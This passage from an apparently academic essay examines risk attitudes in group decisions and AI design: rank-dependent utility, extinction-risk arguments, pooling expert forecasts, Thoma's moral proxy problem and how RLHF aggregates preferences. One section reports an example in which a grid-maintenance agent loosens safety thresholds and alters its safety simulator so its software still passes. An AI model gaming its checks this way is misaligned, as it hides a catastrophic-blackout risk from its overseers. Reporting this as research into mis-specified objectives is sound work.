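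Mogensen shows this with two people who both have the preferences Allais described. One plan gives Afryea gamble A and Beom-seok gamble D. The other gives Afryea gamble B and Beom-seok gamble C. Both people prefer the second plan. But whichever ticket comes up, the plans pay out the same two amounts and differ only in who gets which. For example, ticket 100 gives one person $1 million and the other nothing under either plan. A planner who cares only about how good the outcome is must be indifferent between the plans, and would need some other moral reason to respect both people's preferences.

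The conflict gets worse when people have different risk functions. Nissan-Rozen (2020), in *Weighing and Aggregating Reasons under Uncertainty*, gives an example with two equally likely states and two people, here called Ann and Bob. Ann is risk-neutral, and Bob's risk function is p².

| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | Value to Ann | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | Ann 0, Bob 2.7 | Ann 7, Bob 2.7 | 3.50 | 2.70 |
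| Equal | 1.9 each | 4.9 each | 3.40 | 2.65 |

Both prefer the unequal plan, yet in either state the equal plan produces more total welfare and distributes it more equally. A planner must therefore give up one of three principles: following unanimous preferences, preferring a plan that is certain to produce more welfare and distribute it more equally, or allowing people to weight outcomes differently from their probabilities. Limiting how risk-avoidant people may be doesn't prevent the conflict, because as long as one person is risk-neutral, Nissan-Rozen can construct such a case for any other person whose weights for the two states differ.

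Simon Blessenohl's *Risk Attitudes and Social Choice* (2020) proves a similar result for people with different risk functions. According to Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020), this result needs much weaker assumptions about the group's ranking than Buchak's theory makes, so it can apply even to a group that doesn't use REU.

A shared convex risk function would prevent the conflict between Ann and Bob. This may lend some support to Buchak's uniform default for strangers, though Nebel finds other conflicts that remain. Buchak asks what a risk-avoidant person would choose behind a veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone. When there is no other uncertainty, the answer is rank-weighted utilitarianism, a weighted average of people's welfare in which the worse off count for more. When the outcome is also uncertain, the person faces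 one large lottery over both who they are and what happens.

The next table gives three of Nebel's options for Cat and Dan. The two states are equally likely, and everyone uses p².

| Option | Cat and Dan in state 1 | Cat and Dan in state 2 | REU for Cat and Dan | Rank-weighted value in each state | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38, 26 | 32, 32 | 30 |
| Y | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32, 32 | 26, 38 | 30 |
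| Z | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 |

Z is best behind the veil, even though Cat and Dan both prefer Y to Z and, by Buchak's own standard for distributions, X is better than Z in both states. A planner behind the veil can't see which welfare levels belong to the same person or which occur together, and would need that information to avoid these results.

Other ways of applying the theory avoid one of the two problems but not both. A planner who calculates each person's REU first respects unanimous preferences but can choose an option that is worse in every state. Evaluating the distribution in each state first prevents this, but the planner can then override unanimous preferences. Suppose a planner using this second method could replace X with a plan that gives Cat an even chance of 32 or 60 instead of 32 or 56, and Dan an even chance of 28 or 32 instead of 24 or 32. Cat and Dan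 would both be better off on any plausible theory of choice. The planner still refuses because the distribution would be worth either 29 or 39 instead of a certain 32, and the planner is cautious about this risk even though only society as a whole faces it.

Returning to expected utility for individuals would not remove every conflict of this kind. In *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, Cibinel (2024) finds, like Fleurbaey and Zuber, that a planner who looks only at welfare can't follow the wishes of both a risk-averse group and a risk-seeking one.

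These problems are less serious for a catastrophe that affects everyone alike. If all residents have the same utility function and always share the same outcome, adding up their REUs is equivalent to applying the average of their risk functions to the whole group. In a valley where half the residents use p and half use p², the dam failure gets a weight of about 0.15%. The most cautious residents don't gain influence as the possible loss grows, whereas they did when their caution came from differences in utility functions.

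### When survival is the gamble

Giving extra weight to the worst outcome protects people from extinction only if extinction is the worst outcome. Richard Pettigrew questioned whether it is in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022). Humanity's survival is a gamble that could turn out very well or terribly, and extinction would end the gamble. Mogensen reports that Pettigrew's simplified model uses apparently reasonable probabilities and values. In this model, bringing about voluntary extinction is better than continued survival if morality requires high risk avoidance.

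To see how this can happen, suppose that a good future is worth 100, a terrible one −100 and extinction 0, and that survival has a 60% chance of leading to a good future. The last row assumes that Buchak's limit of reasonable caution is a power function.

| Risk function | Value of survival | Chance of a good future at which survival matches extinction |
|---|---|---|
| p (expected utility) | +20 | 50% |
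| p² | −28 | 71% |
| Buchak's limit | −47 | 76% |

The result depends on how likely and how bad the terrible futures are. If even the worst realistic future were better than extinction, risk avoidance would strengthen the case for survival.

Whether a risk-avoidant planner supports reducing extinction risk also depends on how much the planner can change that risk. With p², certain extinction ranks above certain survival in this example. But if extinction has a 10% chance, eliminating it raises the value of the future from −29.9 to −28.0. If extinction has a 50% chance, reducing it to 40% lowers the value from −27.0 to −29.3. Because p² is convex, an extra percentage point of probability for a good future counts for more when a good future is already likely. A planner with the same values could therefore oppose a small reduction in extinction risk in one situation and support it in another.

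Pettigrew uses the argument to question the practice of combining a theory of population ethics with a theory of choice and following the result, whatever it is, and does not present the argument as a plan of action.

Mogensen replies that respect for other people's risk attitudes can't support the conclusion. Pettigrew first adds up welfare in each outcome and then applies a collective risk function, an average that gives the more risk-averse people more weight. As the case of Afryea and Beom-seok showed, that method can go against what everyone wants. Respect for individuals seems to require calculating each person's REU instead. But many of the people whose welfare is at stake will exist only if humanity survives. They have no level of welfare in the outcomes where they don't exist, so their REU is undefined.

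In a 2023 response, Pettigrew argues that the planner has to justify only the choice of risk function to the people affected, because moral theory and evidence can settle the values and probabilities. Mogensen finds this unconvincing. A planner who gave Afryea and Beom-seok the plan they both disliked could defend it by pointing to their shared risk function. But every other risk function would permit the same choice, so the defence doesn't depend on their attitudes.

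There are several ways to extend person-by-person evaluation to people who may never exist:

- A planner could consider only the people who are certain to exist. Mogensen thinks this is reasonable, but it makes risk attitudes largely irrelevant to the long-run future.
- Some philosophers assign non-existence a welfare of zero. The calculation then works, but Mogensen finds it incredible that people who don't exist have any level of welfare.
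- A planner could calculate each person's REU on the assumption that a particular population exists, then apply the risk function again across the possible populations. In an example that Mogensen credits to Timothy Luke Williamson, adding a person with a life worth living in one of three states, and changing nothing else, lowers the score from 6.67 to 4.56.

Mogensen knows of no principle that both gives acceptable results when the population varies and respects risk attitudes when it is fixed. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, come close to providing one. They prove an aggregation theorem for varying populations that requires none of the expected utility axioms. But they also find that adding the Pareto principle essentially brings back strong independence, the main axiom that Buchak rejects.

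The reply removes one reason for risk avoidance, but it doesn't refute Pettigrew's calculation. A total utilitarian who is risk-avoidant for another reason would still have to accept its result or reject the model's values and probabilities.

### When people disagree about the probabilities

All these rules assume that the group has agreed on the probabilities. If it hasn't, it could combine its members' probabilities into one set and their utilities into one function, then maximise expected utility. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that no such procedure can always satisfy the ex ante Pareto principle unless one person dictates the result. Philippe Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the group combines beliefs and utilities separately.

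Suppose Ann is 90% sure that a higher reservoir would attract tourists, and Bob is 90% sure that it wouldn't. Ann wants tourists and Bob wants quiet. If the water is raised, each gains 1 unit of utility if they get their wish and loses 1 if they don't, and the work itself lowers each person's utility by 0.1. Ann and Bob both expect a gain of 0.7, so they both want the water raised. But if tourists come, Ann's utility is 0.9 and Bob's is −1.1, and if they don't, the numbers are reversed. The total is −0.2 either way, so a planner who adds up utilities will leave the water at its current level, whatever probability of tourists the group adopts.

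The planner could instead let Ann and Bob each use their own probabilities and add up the results. That satisfies the Pareto principle, but it means choosing an option whose total utility is certain to be lower. As Nissan-Rozen notes, John Broome argued in 1987 that we should calculate each person's good with the same probabilities for everyone.

Ann and Bob agree only because they disagree about both the facts and what they want. Mongin called this "spurious unanimity" in 2016 and, as Cibinel reports, suggested that the Pareto principle shouldn't apply to it. This seems right, since at least one of them must be badly mistaken about the tourists. Cibinel defends the principle only for people who share the same evidence and probabilities.

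The problem is simpler if everyone agrees about how bad a catastrophe would be and disagrees only about whether it will happen. Any probability between the lowest and highest estimates then respects unanimous preferences. But that can leave a very wide range. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and another at 0.01%. The average is about 5%. The alternative is to convert the estimates to odds, 1 to 9 and 1 to 9,999, and take the geometric mean:

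√(1/9 × 1/9,999) ≈ 0.00333, which is a probability of about 0.33%.

The first method makes the catastrophe count for fifteen times as much as the second.

| Estimates | Average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.33% |
| One of 10% and nine of 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.020% |
| 10% and 0.0001% | 5.0% | 0.033% |

Averaging the experts' probabilities gives a lot of influence to whoever is most worried. If nine out of ten experts put the risk at 0.01% and the tenth puts it at 10%, the average is still about 1%. The geometric method gives extreme optimists more influence. A single estimate of zero would reduce the group's probability to zero, which is dangerous for a system meant to guard against disasters.

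Averaging makes sense if each expert has a different model of the world and the planner thinks the models are equally likely to be right. The geometric method has the advantage of giving the same result whether the group pools its estimates before or after everyone learns something new. Suppose a warning sign appears that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming. Averaging gives 26% if the experts update first and 35% if the planner averages their estimates and then updates. Geometric pooling gives 3.2% in either order.

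The choice between these methods can matter far more than the choice of risk function. Applying p² to the geometric result raises the catastrophe's weight from 0.33% to 0.66%. Applying it to the average raises the weight from 5% to 9.8%, almost thirty times the lowest figure. A designer who averages the estimates and then adds risk avoidance should check that each step has its own justification, since a general wish to be cautious could easily motivate both.

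### What experts estimate for AI

Disagreement on this scale may be realistic for AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous estimates and reasons and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

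| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe, current practices | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

In Saeri and colleagues' expert panel, the mean probability of catastrophe if current practices continue was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval for the mean was 16.9% to 26.4%, but individual opinions varied more widely. The experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes were. One put the chance of catastrophe from governance failures at 40%, while the panel's mean was about 14%. Some expected AI systems that pursue their own goals to be capable of sustained attacks on infrastructure by 2030, while others thought the danger implausible with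 current designs.

Because these figures are averages, a worried minority can raise them a lot. The panel may also have been more worried than other experts, since some participants nominated themselves and all rated only risks in their own fields. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but one tournament defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths, which explains part of the gap. Averaging 21.5% and 0.01% would give about 11%, and pooling the odds would give 0.5%, but neither number would be the probability of any particular event. An AI system that used the panel's 21.5% as a probability of extinction would make an even bigger mistake, because the survey counts even a $100 billion loss as catastrophic.

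The system would also need to know how the risks are related. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the panel for the chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes would happen, and they expect the risks to be correlated. The panel's mean estimates would imply a chance of more than 90% if the risks were independent, but 21.5% if the less likely catastrophes happened only alongside the most likely one.

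## For whom an AI system takes risks

The planners considered so far make one decision for one group. An AI system may make the same kind of decision thousands of times for different people, and how much risk it should take can depend on whom it acts for. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. A system can stand in for "low-level agents", such as the owner of a self-driving car, who would otherwise face each choice alone, or for "high-level agents", such as designers and regulators, who decide how thousands of systems will behave.

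### One rescue or a hundred

In Thoma's main example, an AI system must choose which of two accidents to send its only rescue team to. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second choice saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue, and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral. Every life counts equally, so diminishing value can't explain their caution. Thoma calls this "pure" risk aversion, meaning caution about value itself.

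A system that stands in for such people should share their caution or let them set it. Standard AI design allows neither. Designers write an objective function that scores outcomes, then train the system to maximise the expected score. If the score is proportional to the number of lives saved, the system takes any gamble that raises the expected number. Thoma argues that this practice tacitly favours the high-level agents.

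From their perspective, gambling looks much better. A designer who has to set one rule for 100 independent rescues can save exactly 100 people by always choosing the certain rescue. Always gambling saves 3X people, where X is the number of successes, and 150 on average. It does worse than the certain rule only if X is 33 or less, and

P(X ≤ 33) ≈ 0.0004.

Thoma concludes that refusing the gamble would now be unreasonably cautious. A driving example has the same structure. A car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers might stay in lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such choices, however, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200 on average and has only a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

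The number of repetitions needed depends on how much better the gamble is. If the chance of saving three people is 34%, gambling still saves slightly more people on average, but over 100 rescues it has a 46% chance of saving fewer. It would take about 27,000 rescues to bring that chance below 1%.

Repeating a gamble doesn't make every risk-averse planner willing to take it either. The economist Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1963 that if someone maximises expected utility and would refuse a gamble whatever had happened before, they must also refuse a series of them. A planner with a CARA coefficient of 0.5 per life values one risky rescue at 0.98 lives and 100 of them at 98, so this planner always prefers the certain rescues. A planner whose utility is the square root of the number of lives saved becomes less risk-averse as the total rises. This planner refuses a single gamble but values 100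 of them at 149.6 lives. Under expected utility, repetition can change a risk-averse planner's choice only if risk aversion falls in this way. Thoma replies to Samuelson that nobody need be inconsistent, because the user and the designer are different agents with different choices to make.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Thoma's calculations assume that the outcomes are independent. That is doubtful when the same model runs in every city, because if it misjudges one kind of accident, it will do so everywhere. In the extreme case, all 100 risky rescues succeed or fail together. The rule then has an even chance of saving 300 people or nobody, which is the original gamble multiplied by 100. Anyone who preferred the certain rescue in the original gamble has the same reason to prefer it in this one.

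A less extreme possibility is a 10% chance that a flaw in the model makes every risky rescue fail. If each rescue otherwise succeeds independently with probability 5/9, any single rescue still has a 50% chance of success. The table shows how likely the gambling rule is to save fewer people than the certain one.

| Number of rescues | Independent | 10% chance of a shared flaw | All succeed or fail together |
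|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 17% | 19% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 10% | 50% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 10% | 50% |

Repetition reduces only the independent part of the risk, just as enlarging a group does not help its members spread a shock that hits them all. The planner with square-root utility values the three versions of 100 rescues at 149.6, 134.7 and 75 lives, and so would refuse the last. When errors coincide, designers have the same reason for caution as their users, so Thoma's two perspectives conflict less.

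Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, expect a few companies and models to dominate AI agents at first, so a handful of decision-makers could in effect replace millions. They cite the flash crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading as a precedent for the trouble that fast, correlated systems can cause. They also observe that many people would refuse a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750 but would accept 100 of them. The chance of losing money overall is 6.7% if the tosses are independent, but 50% if one toss decides all 100 bets.

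Even when risks are independent, a nearly certain total may be of little use to the people who bear those risks. Suppose one model manages 1,000 valleys like the one in the reservoir example, where every resident has CRRA utility with γ = 3. To each resident, raising the water is as bad as a sure loss of €3,744. If dam failures are independent and the valleys agree to compensate one another, raising the water becomes as good as a sure gain of almost €909. Without that agreement, each resident still faces the original gamble, however predictable the total is. No agreement among the valleys can help if one software fault would break every dam.

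One argument for risk neutrality about deaths holds even when errors coincide. If people are equally likely to be any of the victims and care only about their own survival, the gambling rule gives each of them a better chance of living. The ex ante Pareto principle then implies that the group should prefer that rule. Thoma's cautious people are thinking as rescuers and drivers, and might choose differently as potential victims. The argument doesn't extend to money, because people can reasonably be cautious about the size of their own losses.

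### Users or designers

Thoma's best argument for having AI systems act on behalf of their users is that reasonable people disagree about risk, and neither a technology company nor a government should impose one attitude on all of them. Letting users adjust the risk settings would avoid this. Users are also closer to the consequences, since they decide to switch the system on, may be in the car when it crashes, and have to live with the memory. It seems unfair to hold them responsible for a choice that makes sense only as part of a policy for 100,000 cars.

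But designers do make thousands of choices at once, and acting as if they didn't would mean ignoring deaths they can foresee. Luck also matters, since two people may use identical cars in the same way and only one may meet a stumbling pedestrian. Thoma cites Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, who argue that it is unfair to blame only the unlucky owner and that all users of such cars should share responsibility. Thoma adds that responsibility could lie with the company that sells the cars, which is another reason to take the designer's perspective. The drawback of that perspective is central control over decisions that people used to make for themselves.

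The two perspectives agree when users gain from coordination. For example, every driver might choose a selfish crash setting and yet prefer a rule that made everyone choose an altruistic one. But if risks are independent, a cautious user gains nothing from a risk-neutral rule for everyone. Thoma doesn't think one perspective fits every context, but insists that designers must choose one before they can state the decision problem. Surveys of moral opinion can't make that choice for them. In an article for the LSE, Thoma criticises MIT's Moral Machine, a website that collected people's answers to crash dilemmas, for assuming that it is right to ask about single cases.

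### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues offer two models for systems that serve individual users. A proxy agent represents its user and copies their attitude to risk, as a personal assistant might. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude set by its developers, and users choose from a menu of such tools, much as employees choose a pension fund. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce an example from the broker Charles Schwab, in which $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown to about $390,000 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The worst loss during that period would have been 14% for the conservative portfolio and 44% for the aggressive one.

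The choice between these models depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. If a financial adviser secretly gambles with a cautious client's savings and wins, someone who sees caution as a strategy for getting money will say the client has lost nothing, but someone who values safety for its own sake will say the client has lost something, and will want a proxy.

People differ in their attitudes to risk. In experiments by Holt and Laury (2002), which Clatterbuck and colleagues review, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse, 13% to 29% were risk-neutral and 6% to 15% were risk-seeking, depending on the stakes and on whether the money was real. Participants became more cautious as the stakes rose, but only when they could win real money. Answers to hypothetical questions about catastrophes may therefore not reliably show how risk-averse people are.

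Measuring one person's attitude precisely is much harder. Different tests rank the same people differently, and someone who arrives at airports at the last minute may be careful with a pension. But a person's attitudes in different areas of life are related. In a survey of 22,000 Germans, answers about risk in driving, health, money and other areas had correlations of around 0.5, and a single underlying trait could account for about 60% of the variation.

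Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend simply asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, a question that predicted behaviour fairly well in a German survey. The system then places them in one of five classes. A travel assistant would send someone who answered 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, and someone who answered 9 or 10 only one hour before. It could later adjust to the person's behaviour, but it shouldn't apply what it learns about flights to decisions about health. Developers would publish each version's track record, such as the share of flights missed and the average time spent in airports.

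They conclude that off-the-shelf tools are usually better, because such rough measurements can't support a faithful proxy and because developers need to be able to exclude reckless settings. Caution about one thing can lead to recklessness about another. For example, a car that serves someone who hates being late might drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit to make sure it arrives on time.

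The proposed scale is much less useful for catastrophes. The CARA and CRRA residents from the first reservoir example might well choose the same number from 0 to 10, even though they value the higher water level very differently. A user's setting also doesn't show what risks other people will accept. An agent that runs an electricity grid, for example, takes risks for millions of people who never chose a setting.

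### Choosing for people who have no say

If people were consistently more careful with others' lives and money than with their own, designers might simply copy them. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference. Instead, the direction depended on the type of decision:

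- In personal matters, such as whether to ask someone out, people took more risks for others than for themselves.
- In medical decisions, they took fewer.
- In financial decisions, they took more risks for others when the options involved gains and fewer when they involved losses.

Most people are cautious about gains but gamble to avoid losses, so both financial shifts could bring choices for others closer to risk neutrality. Batteux and colleagues had predicted this, on the theory that people feel weaker emotions when deciding for someone else. But most of the financial studies involved small sums, so they are a poor guide to how people would choose for others when disaster is possible.

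Doctors may be cautious partly to protect themselves. Batteux and colleagues cite evidence that doctors choose more conservative treatments for patients than for themselves because they fear legal action. They also cite an investment experiment in which people took more risks for others, but not when they had to answer for their decisions. AI developers worry about liability too, so a cautious product doesn't necessarily reflect what its users want.

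Consent is a better reason for caution. To support a risk-avoidant default for strangers, Buchak gives the example of a carpool driver who discovers that the rear seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to make them late by getting the seatbelts repaired. Buchak takes this to be part of ordinary morality. The meta-analysis only partly supports that view, since people are more cautious for others than for themselves in medicine but not in general. However, how people behave in experiments can't establish what they owe one another.

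Imposing a risk can't always require consent, or nobody could drive. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's proposal that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic may meet this standard, but a reservoir policy that enriches one half of the valley and endangers the other does not, even if the total gain is large.

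### Irreversible harm and mistaken objectives

Repeating an independent gamble doesn't make it safe if one bad result ends the series. A policy with a 1% chance of ruin each year has a 63% chance of causing ruin within a century, however well it does in the other years.

Irreversible harm can also give a risk-neutral planner a reason to wait. Suppose a policy has a 90% chance of producing a benefit of 20 and a 10% chance of doing permanent harm of 100. Acting now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. If a trial can reveal whether the policy is harmful but the delay reduces the benefit to 18, waiting is worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. If people could repair the harm and limit the total loss to 5, acting now would be worth 17.5, which is more than waiting for the trial.

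A more fundamental danger is that the system's objective is wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a designer whose preferences are too complex to write down. The designer gives an AI agent a fixed proxy for those preferences, which scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. A highly capable agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

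In their example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns a higher score when there are fewer outages and when the software passes safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes, which creates a risk of a catastrophic blackout. A less capable agent couldn't have done this. The designer can fix any particular loophole, but there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

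Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The higher one is what the agent could achieve without knowing anything about its environment or the designer's wishes, roughly the value of leaving things as they are. The lower one is the value that results when a capable agent pursues an objective unrelated to those wishes. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V between the two. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

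(1/p) · [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))].

Here ε is a number slightly above the lower baseline, and p is the highest average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome. The part in square brackets reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy has to cover many alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

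This conclusion depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare. With V = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p equal to one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 0.3 gigabytes. Any AI developer could supply that much, though the formula doesn't guarantee that it would be enough. The theorem also assumes that the agent can't learn anything about one outcome's value from the value of another. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly among similar outcomes, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could still be enormous.

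If Marklund and colleagues are right, a more risk-averse group utility function offers no protection, because it is another fixed way of scoring outcomes. Limiting how hard the agent optimises does help, and developers already do this when they keep a model close to an earlier version of itself or stop its training early. They prove that under a mild condition, however little information the designer can convey, some proxy combined with weak enough optimisation does better than the higher baseline. They leave open whether the danger applies to models that no longer learn after training, and whether continually updating the objective from human feedback would avoid it. Mass deployment makes the problem worse, since every copy of a model can share the same mistaken objective.

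### What caution costs

A cautious system can do serious harm by giving up benefits. In Thoma's driving example, 100,000 cars that stay in lane kill about 100 more people than the same number that change lanes. Limiting an agent's capabilities also limits what it can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues want safeguards that don't require this sacrifice.

Clatterbuck and colleagues make a similar objection to Buchak's default, which treats a missed gain as less serious than an equal loss. They argue that future income is worth having for the same reasons as past income, so treating the two differently already assumes the risk aversion that the default is meant to justify. They add that the choice of default will reflect the developers' own attitude to risk, which users may not share.

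The cost is greatest when a few cautious people determine the choice for everyone. Buchak concludes that someone who chooses for a group should follow the most risk-averse of its reasonable members. Suppose one resident of the valley has γ = 3 and the other 999,999 have γ = 1. Under this rule, the water stays low, at a cost equivalent to €767 for each of the others, or about €767 million in all. Under a weighted sum with equal marginal utilities at present wealth, the cautious resident would have almost no influence on this decision.

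When each person's outcome is separate, as with pensions, designers can avoid this problem by letting people choose how much risk to take. That isn't possible when everyone shares one outcome, such as the water level in a valley, so a rule that protects the most cautious resident has to override everyone else's preferences.

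## The risk attitudes of trained AI systems

Developers of language models rarely write down a group utility function. A model's attitude to risk is largely a by-product of training, in which many people compare pairs of answers. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that developers usually combine people's preferences implicitly or not at all.

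### How training combines preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

P(people prefer a to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

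*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) shows that, because the reward model has no information about who made each choice, it learns an average of different groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the comparisons. In Harsanyi's theorem, group utility is instead a weighted sum of individual utilities. The two can differ greatly, because a choice shows which answer a person prefers but not how strongly.

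Suppose that raising the reservoir would certainly bring 60% of residents €1,000 each and cost the other 40% €90,000 each, an average loss of €35,400. If all residents pick the option that is better for themselves, raising the water wins 60% of the comparisons and scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than keeping the present level. The scores would be the same if the other 40% lost only €1 each.

With more than two options, the result is a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of the votes against the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen options. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's income. In their example,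 most users of a chatbot that advises students on university applications are well off. These users slightly prefer answers that don't mention a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, although a minority badly needs the information.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's Borda count is the average, across people, of the share of options that each person likes no better than that one. Training thus replaces each person's utilities with ranks. Zero-to-one scaling also gives everyone the same range, but unlike ranking, it preserves the relative distances between a person's utilities.

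This matters for catastrophes because an option that ranks last can't rank any lower. Suppose a person's utilities for the options are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A fall in utility from 0 to −1 lowers an option's rank by 34 percentage points, but a fall from −2 to −4 lowers it by only 2. Among the worst outcomes, ranking therefore counteracts the extra weight that a concave utility function gives to large losses.

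Pooled training ranks options by expected utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. That condition fails when one option is dangerous for some people and harmless for others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by expected utility from anonymous comparisons alone, so more data can't solve the problem in general.

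### Why sure answers reveal little about disasters

Annotators usually compare finished answers. These are choices between certain outcomes, which show almost nothing about attitudes to risk. In the original reservoir example, residents with γ = 1 and γ = 3 disagree about raising the water, but they would make the same choice between any two guaranteed amounts.

In principle, inconsistent choices contain more information, because the reward model's formula implies that people often disagree about options with similar scores and almost never about options with very different ones. But the rate of disagreement can't measure how bad a disaster is. Suppose the benefit of a higher water level is worth one point, so that people choose it over the present level 73% of the time. A dam failure with a probability of 0.001 outweighs that benefit only if it is more than 999 points worse than the present.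 If it were just 20 points worse, someone would choose the dam failure once in about 500 million comparisons. If it were 999 points worse, they would choose it once in a number of comparisons that has 434 digits. No data set could be large enough to distinguish these two cases. Even if one were, the scores would measure how reliably people distinguish between options, which may have little to do with the gambles they would accept.

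Developers could ask annotators to compare risky plans instead. The answers would depend partly on how the plans are worded, as they do in surveys about accidents. Annotators also can't respond to a risk they don't notice, and code that fails once in a million runs may look just like code that never fails.

### Objectives that protect minorities

Chakraborty and colleagues use film reviews to demonstrate the problem. Most of the people in their data want positive reviews, and a minority wants short ones. A language model trained with a single reward model wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. To fix this, they sort annotators into groups with similar preferences, fit a reward model to each group, and train the language model to maximise the lowest expected score among the groups.

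If the scores are utilities measured from the present water level, this objective lets a cautious minority in the valley keep the water low. Buchak's rule of following the most risk-averse reasonable member does the same. If everyone has the same utility function, everyone has the same score, so attending to the lowest one adds no caution. In either case, comparisons of sure answers could not supply the scores.

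Siththaranjan and colleagues propose an explicitly risk-averse objective. Their reward model predicts a probability distribution of scores for each answer, and the developer ranks answers by the 1st percentile of that distribution instead of the average. They tested this on data in which half the comparisons were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without labeling which were which. The jailbreak rate in the table is how often a reward model scores a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to elicit harm. Accuracy is how often it matches people's judgments of which answer to an ordinary question is more helpful.

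| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of scores, both, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution of scores, both, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the 1st percentile more than halved the jailbreak rate without reducing accuracy. These tests used ready-made answers, so they don't show how a chatbot trained with this objective would behave.

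The method also guards against a different kind of risk than that of a dam failure, because the spread of scores comes from disagreement between people or between criteria. If everyone approves of a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, its predicted scores lie close together and it incurs almost no penalty. The 1st percentile ignores how low the scores below it are.

### Optimising welfare with limits on harm

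*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* starts from each person's own preferences instead of pooled comparisons. It describes every option by a list of features, such as how long a kidney patient has waited, and assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. Let α be the difference in features between the two options in a question, and p the probability that the model picks the first. The model's impact is the average of α·(p − ½) over all the questions it will face. Person n's welfare, compared with tossing a coin for every answer, is then

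Uₙ = θₙ·ψ,

where θₙ is the list of weights the person puts on the features and ψ is the impact.

Welfare is a complicated function of the model's parameters but a linear function of its impact. The achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, so linear programming can find the one with the highest total welfare. A limit on the harm to any person or group is another linear constraint. Once the planner has chosen an impact, the method finds parameters that produce it or come as close as desired.

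For example, suppose a model faces two questions equally often, and its answers affect Ann and Bob.

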